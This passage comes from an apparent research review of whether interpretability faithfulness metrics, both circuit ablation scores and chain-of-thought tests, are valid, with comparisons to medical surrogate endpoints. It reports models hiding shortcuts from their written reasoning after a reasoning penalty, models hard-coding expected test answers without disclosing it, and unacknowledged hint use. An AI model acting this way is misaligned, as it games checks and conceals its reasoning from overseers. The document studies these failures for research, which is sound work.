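This shows that small changes in the surrounding signals can decide which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because Geng and colleagues ran no matched controls. If restoring signals tends to change any close ranking, up to 50 attempts would often reverse a correct ranking too. Geng and colleagues caution against using restoration as a better score, since the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself.

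### Is held-out behaviour the right yardstick?

The study's measure, agreement with the model's answers, is itself a surrogate. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match those answers without containing the mechanism that produced them, so they claim to have shown errors about behaviour, not about mechanisms. They point out that the known InterpBench circuits agree with their models on at least 97% of answers, and that agreement generally falls as more of the circuit is replaced. This shows that the measure can detect a damaged circuit, but not that it can rank two good ones.

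Counting right answers can also be a worse test than the score it is supposed to check. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL score of −0.0008 but counts as wrong, while one that gives them 90% and 10% has a score of −0.49 but counts as right. The study would record this as a misranking by the KL score, even though the first circuit is closer to the model.

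The yardstick also uses resampling, which gives scores that use resampling an advantage over scores that use means or zeros. The agreement rates of 79%, 67% and 51% are therefore not a fair comparison of the three types of ablation, and a yardstick based on zeros might have ranked them differently.

On InterpBench, ranking circuits by how often they agree with the model sometimes conflicts with what researchers know about the mechanism. In three of the ten tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model on essentially every answer, while the known circuit agreed on between 97.8% and 99.4%. Zero ablation scored the known circuit higher in all 85 comparisons with these discovered circuits, which the study counts as misrankings. Resampling never scored the known circuit higher, which the study counts as success. The discovered circuits may still be right. In one of the tasks, the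 program's own graph has 14 connections, but the known circuit has 177 because Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of its components. A discovered circuit with 177 connections could include all 14 and still differ from the known circuit. Counting how many of those 14 each circuit contains would be a more direct test.

On another InterpBench task, zero ablation scored circuits with three-quarters of their connections randomly replaced above the known circuit in all 30 comparisons, which is an error by any standard. The benchmark's design may partly explain this, since Gupta and colleagues had found that components outside the known circuit can matter when their activations are set to zero. Under resampling, the score made no ranking errors in 810 comparisons between an original circuit and a version with half or three-quarters of its parts replaced. Resampling scores therefore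 seem safe for rejecting a badly wrong circuit, but doubts remain about using them to choose between more similar circuits.

### How much depends on the analyst?

Researchers had worried about the choice of ablation before this study. In 2024 Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that circuit faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in method. Mahale summarises their conclusion as saying that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. Mahale used the software they had released to study explanation multiplicity, and found that different settings usually led to conflicting statements about one task in GPT-2 small.

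The choice of score even affected whether there was a circuit to report. Mahale accepted a circuit only if it passed a threshold on the chosen score, and 52% of the 15,840 combinations of settings produced none. Only 13 of 3,960 combinations failed with comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing the circuit, but 78% failed with sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works by itself.

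The accepted circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and this variation in size caused much of the disagreement. The share of pairs with different statements fell from 73% to 27% when the circuits had the same size. Geng and colleagues were therefore right to compare only circuits of equal size. The share was 42% for random circuits of equal size, so the discovered circuits did contain some information about the model. But 27% is still a lot of disagreement for a regulatory filing.

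Mahale also found that the circuits seldom shared parts or errors. The median pair had 4% of its connections in common. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether an example was right or wrong, little more than expected by chance given their accuracy. These differences are weaker evidence of different mechanisms than they may seem. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits at the least accurate sizes got only about half the examples right, so they would naturally make different mistakes.

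The wording of the prompts also matters. Wu and colleagues identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts written from several templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to the template, with almost no overlap between them. A circuit that handles only some of the templates could therefore get a fairly good score when averaged over all of them. They doubt that researchers can find one circuit for a whole task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

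### Different circuits with one mechanism

Circuits that look different can also be interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. The model gets a random sequence of words, and when the first few appear again, it has to produce the word that followed them the first time. The researchers ran ACDC separately on rarer and more common words, which gave 75 circuits in five Pythia models.

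Most of the apparent difference between the circuits for rare and common words was noise in the search. In the largest model, two circuits found from different samples of equally common words shared only 39% of their combined connections, hardly more than the 37% shared by circuits for words from different frequency groups. Connections found for only one frequency group improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

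The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. When they ran the same tests on these transformers, they found two distinct mechanisms.

Misranking two circuits hardly matters if they implement the same mechanism and differ by two answers in 300. A useful test of a faithfulness score would therefore include some pairs of circuits that researchers know to be equivalent, and check that the score gives them nearly equal values.

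### The case for ablation scores

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) make a good case in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that ablation can identify a real mechanism when the model is simple enough. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

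Their defence has three parts. The circuits are sufficient, because they perform the task with everything else ablated. They are necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely damages performance. They are also small enough for people to trace by hand. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Sufficiency adds the least evidence, because the search selected circuits for performing well under mean ablation. Necessity is more independent evidence, but it cannot identify one circuit as the best either. In the Pythia models, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, even though the circuits differed in structure.

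The most convincing evidence came from a prediction about the intact model. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The intact model made this mistake, and its errors tracked the strength of the signal they had identified. Context distortion cannot explain the result because nothing had been ablated.

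The same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness is not limited to sparse models. Ordinary models could be using the same averaging method, but long lists could also cause this mistake for several reasons, which would make the prediction a less specific test of the circuit. The team traced only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and they concede that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. For full confidence, they want a form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

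Sparse models may well suffer less from context distortion, since each part receives fewer outside signals, but Geng and colleagues did not test any sparse models. Sparsity may not help with varied wording. Wu and colleagues used sparse training to try to make a model use one circuit for all templates, but found no strong evidence that it worked. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The bracket test is easier to reuse. Researchers could take two circuits with similar scores, work out an input on which they predict different answers, and see which answer the intact model gives.

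## Do tests of written explanations detect unfaithful ones?

The usual tests can detect some unfaithful explanations, but not reliably. In the fullest comparison so far, the best test identified the faithful explanation in a pair 56% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and task. Most other tests performed close to chance. Even the best one fell to about 50% on some tasks when the researchers changed the experimental setup. Other teams have nevertheless started training models to score well on it.

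### Four ways to damage a chain of thought

Researchers can edit a chain of thought and check whether the model still gives the same answer. Lanham and colleagues described four such edits in 2023. Each test relies on an assumption about how the text affects the answer.

| Test | Edit to the text | Sign of unfaithfulness | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it short | Same answer | The model needs the whole text to reach its answer |
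| Adding mistakes | Insert an error | Same answer | The model follows the text, errors included |
| Paraphrasing | Reword it | Different answer | The meaning matters, and the exact wording doesn't |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with dots | Same answer | The content matters, and not just the extra computation that a longer text allows |

These assumptions can fail. A model may solve an easy sum exactly as its text describes without needing the written steps, and early answering would then wrongly count the text as unfaithful. A model may also correct an inserted mistake, and the mistake test would then wrongly count its text as unfaithful too.

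A more basic problem is that all four tests measure whether the text affects the answer, but a faithful explanation must also describe what affected the answer. Suppose a question contains a hint that the answer is C, and the model writes a bogus argument that ends "so the answer is C". Replacing that argument with dots may well change the answer, so the explanation would pass even though it never mentions the hint.

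### Diagnosticity

To find out how well such tests work, researchers need pairs of explanations in which they know which one is more faithful. Chan and colleagues defined the diagnosticity of a metric F as the probability that it ranks such a pair correctly:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here u ≻ v means that explanation u is more faithful than v, and u ≻_F v means that the metric gives u the higher score. This is sign agreement applied to pairs of explanations for the same answer. Because the model and question are the same within each pair, differences in task difficulty cannot cause the agreement.

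Some pairs may be mislabeled. Chan and colleagues proved that if each label is correct with probability above 1 − ε, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true value. For example, if a metric is right 90% of the time but a random 20% of the labels are reversed, its measured diagnosticity is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If more than half are reversed, a good metric scores below 0.5.

Chan and colleagues used random importance values as the unfaithful half of each pair. There is no equivalent for written explanations, because random text isn't an explanation.

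### Pairs from edited models

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by editing facts in models. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. They give both explanations to the same copy and check which one the metric scores higher. Both explanations are fluent and false in the real world, so a metric can't succeed by favouring the more plausible one.

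In the main experiment, they made each edit by stating the new fact at the start of the prompt. They also constructed the explanations themselves, because an edited model doesn't always mention the edited fact. There were four tasks:

- **Fact-checking** used yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy** used 1,000 questions such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" what. One copy has Paris as the capital of France. The other has a different capital but still places Paris in France, so it can reach the same answer only by matching cities to countries.
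- **Object counting** used 1,000 questions such as how many of a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit are fruits. The answer is two, and it is still two for a copy that treats the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture.
- **Multi-step reasoning** used 200 questions that need several facts, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. The copies disagree about one of the facts, so most of the explanation is the same for both.

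For the four text edits, the score depends on the probability of the model's answer before the edit, $\hat z$, and after it, $\hat z'$. If damaging the text lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is $\hat z - \hat z' = 0.3$. For paraphrasing, where a change counts against the explanation, the same drop gives a score of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Zaman and Srivastava tested two other metrics. Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. CC-SHAP works for both a chain of thought and an explanation given after the answer. Each cell below gives diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

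| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
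| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Only the filler test was significantly better than chance in all eight cases. Simulatability stayed near 0.5 because it nearly always gave both explanations the same score, and a tie counts as half a success.

The original versions of the four text edits recorded only whether the answer changed. These versions performed near chance on Qwen, with diagnosticity between 0.44 and 0.57. The filler test, for instance, scored 0.50 on fact-checking instead of 0.83. Researchers who report only how often an answer changed are using the weaker version.

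The experiment also leaves out a popular kind of test, such as the hint test, that changes the input and has the model write a new explanation. It does so because a metric must be able to score an explanation that someone else supplies.

### Does editing produce sound pairs?

These results depend on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If an edit worked, the faithful explanation should have lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. It did in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. They therefore call the analogy results unreliable.

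Perplexity is a weak check for unfaithful explanations, because a sentence that repeats a fact from the prompt will have low perplexity whether or not the model used that fact to reach its answer.

Judging by its formula, the filler test may have a similar problem. Two explanations look almost the same once dots have replaced them, so $\hat z'$ is nearly equal for both. If the model's answer is also the same, the ranking depends mostly on $\hat z$, the model's confidence after reading the intact explanation. In every task except analogy, the unfaithful explanation contradicts the new fact in the prompt, which could lower that confidence by itself. The test may therefore detect the contradiction rather than whether the model relied on the explanation. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced each whole explanation with the same short filler, which made the damaged texts identical, diagnosticity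 rose on three tasks and stayed level on counting.

They also tried MEMIT, which edits the new fact into the model's weights, so the prompt doesn't contain it. In a separate experiment, they used explanations that the edited models wrote. The table shows how well the filler test worked on Qwen in each case.

| Set-up | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in prompt, constructed explanations | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
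| Fact in weights, constructed explanations | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | Not run |
| Fact in prompt, model's own explanations | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Failed edits could explain some of the drop. MEMIT did much worse than the prompt method on the perplexity check for fact-checking. But it did better on that check for counting, where the filler test still fell to chance. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method makes little difference overall, because the differences outside fact-checking were not significant. That conclusion covers the metrics as a group, so it is less reassuring about the filler test in particular.

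The model-written explanations are closer to what people read in practice, but it is less certain that the two explanations in a pair differ in faithfulness, because in analogy and counting they often failed to reflect the edit. Paraphrasing was the best test overall for model-written explanations.

The ranking of the tests also depends on whether the score accounts for the direction of the change in probability. In the first version of the study, from February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava used only the size of the change. On fact-checking with Gemma, the filler test's diagnosticity was 0.28 in that version and 0.89 in the published one. An unfaithful explanation can lower the model's confidence, which then recovers when dots replace the text. If the score ignores direction, that recovery counts as evidence of faithfulness. In the first version, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics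 often failed to beat chance and that paraphrasing was the most reliable.

### Results by model size

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the main experiment with four of the metrics on instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Simulatability stayed at 0.5 throughout. Each table cell lists the other metrics' results in order of model size.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
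|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.58 / 0.69 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.36 / 0.22 | 0.66 / 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.50 / 0.68 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.36 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.46 / 0.43 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.49 / 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.30 / 0.39 / 0.62 | 0.39 / 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.44 / 0.42 / 0.52 |

There is no consistent trend with size. Other things matter too, since the 7-billion-parameter model here scored 0.58 on fact-checking with the filler test, while the Qwen model of the same size in the main experiment scored 0.83.

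The paraphrasing test did far worse than chance on counting in the two larger models, where it scored the unfaithful explanation higher almost 90% of the time. One possible reason is that a faithful explanation makes the model more confident before the rewording, so its confidence can drop more if the rewording garbles the text. The test counts that drop as a sign of unfaithfulness.

### Tests that look inside the model

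Two studies from 2026 measure what happens inside the model as well as how its answer changes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran each question twice, once with an immediate answer and once with a chain of thought. They used an SAE to list the features active at the answer in each run, and kept only questions where both runs gave the same answer. Several of their scores measure how much the two sets of features overlap. Another, Δp, measures whether the shared features matter:

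$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer with the shared features removed})$$

Overlap was a poor predictor of causal effect. Across five models and four datasets, an explanation with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median Δp, compared with 50% for all explanations. The Prentice criteria were designed to address this gap between correlation and effect.

To validate Δp, the researchers removed the same number of other active features instead of the shared ones. The answer's probability barely moved, even when they matched the overall size of the change. This shows that the shared features matter to the answer. But they had no explanations of known faithfulness, so they could not calculate diagnosticity.

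Δp also does not measure what the text says. If a hint drives the answer in both runs, the hint's features may be among the shared ones. Removing them would lower the answer's probability, so the explanation would get a high score even if it never mentioned the hint. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the text does not always mention important shared features. Δp also varies by layer, differing by as much as 0.3 between adjacent layers in one Llama model.

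Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide faithfulness into three properties. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

- The text is sufficient if it determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds nothing further about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- It is necessary if changing the text changes the answer.

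The filler test checks whether a model needs its written explanation to reach its answer, not whether the explanation is complete. When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, the explanation is incomplete, because the hint affects the answer without passing through the text.

They measured sufficiency by how uncertain a separate model was about the answer when given only the reasoning. For completeness and necessity, they calculated how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each token, then compared the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the reasoning's. They also blocked the answer's access to the prompt or to the reasoning and measured how far the answer probabilities shifted.

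A validation test of these scores compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four AI judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The uncertainty and sensitivity scores ranked Qwen as more faithful, as expected. The score for blocking access to the reasoning incorrectly ranked DeepSeek as more faithful, and the difference was statistically significant.

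This comparison used many questions but only one pair of models, and a score unrelated to faithfulness would rank a single pair correctly half the time. The models also differ in more than faithfulness. For example, the sensitivity shares add up contributions from every token, so a model could score better just by writing longer reasoning.

### When a score becomes a training target

Optimising a metric too hard is also a danger with written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

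If the true endpoint is the number of shortcuts taken, the surrogate was not on the causal path to it. Discussing a shortcut doesn't cause the model to take it, so suppressing the discussion may not prevent the shortcut. If the true endpoint is the faithfulness of the reasoning, the case looks more like CAST, because the penalty did its own harm while the surrogate improved. Rewarding admissions could fail in the opposite way, since a model might learn to mention hints it had not used.

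In *CASE*, a separate team (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) changed models to make their answers depend more on their reasoning. They trained the models to give the answer that the reasoning supported, using examples in which that answer was wrong, the question contained a misleading cue, or the question was missing. They also added a mask that hides the question, but not the answer options, once the model starts to answer. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school science questions. The filler score is the share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning.

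| Version | Accuracy | Filler tokens | Early answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 |

Almost all the improvement comes from the mask. The mask applies only after the model has finished reasoning, so the mask-only version writes its reasoning just as the original model does. When the question is hidden and dots replace the reasoning, the model can use little except the answer options. Guessing among four options would change the answer about 75% of the time.

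With the mask, the answer depends more on the reasoning, which improves one part of faithfulness. But reasoning that concealed a hint before would still conceal it, and the model would follow that reasoning to its misleading conclusion. The question can also still influence the answer without appearing in the written reasoning because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the model's internal activity at the reasoning tokens carries information from the question.

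The study uses the filler and early-answering tests because Zaman and Srivastava had found them among the most reliable. But that evidence came from models without the mask, and the mask changes what a high score means, much as fluoride changed what a bone density reading meant. Two other scores in the study are also close to the training examples, since both are measured by replacing either the reasoning or the question and checking the answer. Even so, on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, the score for direct dependence on the question got worse in two of the three models.

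Jia and colleagues have better evidence that training can make reasoning more faithful, because they checked behaviour they had not rewarded. They kept the reward for correct answers but changed how the model learned from it. In their most consistent method, only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the model's weight updates.

In one experiment, models repaired faulty code and earned a reward for passing visible tests. Under every training method, including ordinary training, models cheated by storing the expected answers in a table. With ordinary training, they almost never revealed this in their reasoning. With three of the four modified methods, they revealed it much more often, and the same three methods made the answer less sensitive to the prompt. This agreement across methods is closer to trial-level evidence than the comparison of two models is, but it comes from a handful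 of training runs on one task.

Another experiment trained a model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed as ordinary training went on, but explicit acknowledgement stayed stable with the modified method. A looser measure of hint use reached about 90%, but it may be too generous. In their arithmetic experiment, Jia and colleagues counted a hint as mentioned if its value appeared in the reasoning, and a model that follows a hint may write that value because it is now the answer. Both mathematics models followed wrong hints about equally often, so the modified training made hint use easier to see but not less frequent.

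## Does validity shown on small models carry over to frontier systems?

Validity on small models carries over to frontier systems only if the relationship between a metric and faithfulness stays the same as models grow, or changes only in ways researchers can measure and correct for. Tests on small models can't show whether this is true. Yet researchers mostly check interpretability metrics on networks far smaller than deployed models, because those are the easiest to give a known mechanism. Medical researchers make the same assumption when they use a surrogate endpoint in a new disease or for a new kind of drug, and it has sometimes been wrong.

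### One surrogate in several cancers

Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. In advanced colorectal cancer, it was once among the best-supported surrogates for overall survival. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2007), in *Progression-free survival is a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer*, estimated the relationship between the two from ten older chemotherapy trials with 3,089 patients. They then tested it on three held-out trials that added a newer drug, irinotecan or oxaliplatin, to the older treatment. The observed effects on survival all fell within the 95% prediction intervals.

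The early evidence depended heavily on one trial. The correlation between the two treatment effects was 0.99 across all ten trials, but 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.04) without that trial. In a later analysis of 22 trials, 12 of which tested newer targeted drugs, Shi, de Gramont and colleagues (2014) found an R² between 0.45 and 0.69. Better treatment after progression probably explains part of the decline. But a correlation of 0.74 is an R² of 0.55, within the later range, so some of the apparent decline may be because the first estimate was too high. A metric that seems to fail on larger models could likewise have been weaker on small ones than a few comparisons suggested.

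The correlation also varies with the type of drug. *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* cites a meta-analysis in which the correlation was 0.52 in trials that included monoclonal antibodies, a class of targeted drug. In seven trials of two such antibodies, cetuximab and panitumumab, it was 0.96.

Progression-free survival has little validity as a surrogate in breast cancer, according to the Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025). The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer on this surrogate but later withdrew the approval because confirmatory trials found no effect on survival. A newer candidate is the time until a second progression. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* reports an R² of 0.51 across 15 breast cancer trials. The R² was only 0.31 across nine trials when the researchers predicted long-term survival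 from effects in the trials' initial reports, which is closer to how a surrogate would be used.

The result is different again in ovarian cancer. *Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival* covers 17 trials with 11,029 patients, and found a high correlation between the two end points for individual patients but a low one across trials. In all three cancers it is plausible that a drug that delays tumour growth will also delay death, so plausibility could not have been used to predict where the surrogate would work.

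### What health agencies require

In *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020) state the strict rule that a surrogate must be validated separately for each disease and each treatment. NICE's *Surrogate endpoints in cost-effectiveness analysis for use in health technology assessment* reviews guidance from 17 agencies that decide whether to pay for drugs. Only five discuss whether validation transfers between contexts, and they generally take a similar view, treating it as context-specific. The table lists what these five compare, with a counterpart for interpretability metrics.

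| What agencies compare | Counterpart for a metric |
|---|---|
| Patient population | Model size, family and training |
| Treatment and how it works | Type of interpretability method, and whether developers optimised the metric |
| Disease and its stage | Type of behaviour |
| Setting in which researchers collected the data | Prompts, layers and type of ablation |

Under German and European guidance, companies should report how well the validation studies match the population, treatment and disease in their application. If the only evidence comes from a different context, they should consider a new validation in a closer one and provide studies of how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome varies. The FDA similarly notes that the surrogates on its public list depend on the disease, the patients, the drug's mechanism and whether other treatments exist.

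Sometimes people have to decide without closer evidence. Bujkiewicz and colleagues describe an assessment of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, that used a surrogate relationship from trials of a different drug, interferon. For such cases, they suggest adding a discrepancy term. Experts judge how far the old relationship might be off for the new drug, and analysts adjust the prediction and widen its uncertainty accordingly.

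Adding such a term to Schultzberg's support-agent example would raise the required evaluation gain from 2.94 points to about 4.0. The original figure assumes a standard deviation of 0.216 around the predicted benefit. If the team moves to a new product and allows for a further discrepancy with a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.216^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.294$. The 0.2 is a guess, but omitting the term assumes that there is no further discrepancy.

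### The assumption behind transfer

Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, spell out an assumption that is usually left implicit in the meta-analytic method. They assume that the trials in the analysis are independent random draws from the set of all trials that researchers could have run in some area. The conclusions apply to a new trial only if it comes from the same set.

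In their own application, the set is every late-stage COVID-19 vaccine trial that someone could have conducted in 2020–2021. They admit that this notion is "arguably vague", but the statistics depend on it. Even strong results from the set do not extend to a vaccine that works by a very different mechanism, because that vaccine falls outside the set. For a metric validated on small transformers, the corresponding set might be every comparison of two circuit-finding methods on models of up to a billion parameters, which would exclude comparisons on frontier models.

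Researchers can relax this assumption if they know how the populations differ. In the 2010s the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, the conditions under which a relationship learned in one population holds in another. They draw one causal diagram for both populations and mark every variable whose causes might differ between them. Suppose a trial took place in a young city and doctors want to use the drug in an older one. If the only mark is on age, they can reweight the results:

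$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here P describes the trial city, P* describes the new one, do(x) means giving treatment x, y is the outcome, and z is age. The doctors take the effect at each age from the trial and the mix of ages from the new city. Reweighting by age gives the wrong answer if the outcome is also marked, because people of the same age then respond differently in the two cities.

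Suppose a metric picks the more faithful explanation 95% of the time for behaviours with simple mechanisms and 60% of the time for complicated ones. If 80% of the behaviours in the small models are simple, overall agreement is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88%. If only 20% are simple in a frontier model, the reweighted figure is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 67%.

Now suppose that 30% of the frontier model's behaviours are of a type that small models lack, such as behaving well only after recognising a test. The small models provide no agreement rate for those. If the other 70% have the same mix as before, they contribute 0.7 × 67% = 47%, so overall agreement could be anything from 47% to 77%.

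Stijven and Gilbert build a version of this adjustment into surrogate validation. They estimate a surrogate index g(X, S), which predicts each patient's outcome from a surrogate S and the patient's characteristics X. The usual method uses S alone and ignores differences in X between trials. They then treat the index as a new surrogate and check, across trials, whether a treatment's effect on the index predicts its effect on the true endpoint. In a vaccine trial, the index could predict different outcomes for an older and a younger person with the same antibody level.

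An interpretability index could predict faithfulness from the metric, the layer, the type of behaviour and the model's size, but it would correct only for differences that someone had measured. Even with size included, an index fitted on models of up to seven billion parameters would have to extrapolate to much larger ones.

Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) distinguish segments from domains in *proxymate*, a software framework that Meta uses to check its proxy measures. A segment is a subgroup within one population, such as users in one age band. A domain is a separate process that generates data, for example after a change over time or an expansion to new countries. Reweighting can correct an unrepresentative sample within a domain, but checking whether a proxy stays valid in a new domain requires separate tests. Larger models look more like a new domain than a new segment, since developers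 change the data, design and training along with the size.

### Twenty agreements out of twenty

Suppose researchers make 20 independent comparisons on small models, and in every one the metric and the known answer favour the same explanation. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

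So even with a perfect record, the metric could be wrong in about one comparison in seven on such models. Researchers would need 59 agreements without an error to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

The bound depends on the comparisons being independent. If the 20 comparisons come from four tasks on each of five models, and a metric tends to work either on all of a model's tasks or on none, there are effectively only five observations. The bound is then $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or about 45%.

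Without a further assumption, the 20 small-model comparisons put no bound on the disagreement rate for larger models. The data would look the same whether the metric were always right or always wrong on frontier models. Assuming that the disagreement rate at most doubles with scale, which is weaker than assuming perfect transfer, gives a bound of 28%. That figure depends heavily on the assumption, and more small-model comparisons cannot make the assumption any safer.

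### What changes as models grow

Larger models appear to represent more features than current tools recover. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. A shortage of latents can change what a score means, because training then determines which features are merged or dropped. On synthetic models, modest changes to the features came with large changes in how well the spurious correlation removal metric tracked SAE quality.

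Frontier developers also use much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This can change how a model's written reasoning relates to its answers. Jia and colleagues found that as ordinary training went on, a model less often acknowledged the hints it followed. A test of written explanations that worked before such training may not work afterwards. The models in Zaman and Srivastava's main comparisons had not been trained to reason at length before answering.

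A method may also capture a smaller share of a larger model's computation. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million latents in 2024, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers can't use a metric computed on the captured part to judge the rest. Replacement networks have the same weakness, because researchers can't test a circuit that the replacement network lacks.

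A metric can also saturate, meaning nearly every option gets close to the best score. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, ties between circuits were more than twice as common on the small InterpBench models as on pretrained ones. Easy tasks therefore provide less evidence about fine distinctions than the number of comparisons suggests.

Scores can also stay the same while errors become more serious. Suppose two models each have a loss of 10.0 when their activations are replaced with zeros. If an SAE raises the smaller model's loss from 2.0 to 2.4, the loss recovered score is 0.95. If an SAE raises the larger model's loss from 1.6 to 2.0, the score is still about 0.95. But each further reduction in loss takes more training than the last, so the same increase of 0.4 loses far more of what the larger model learned.

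### Can an open model explain a closed one?

Outsiders cannot inspect most frontier models, so they study open ones and hope the findings apply. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested this kind of transfer by measuring how closely 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families resembled one another. They had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because those models' interfaces do not provide output probabilities.

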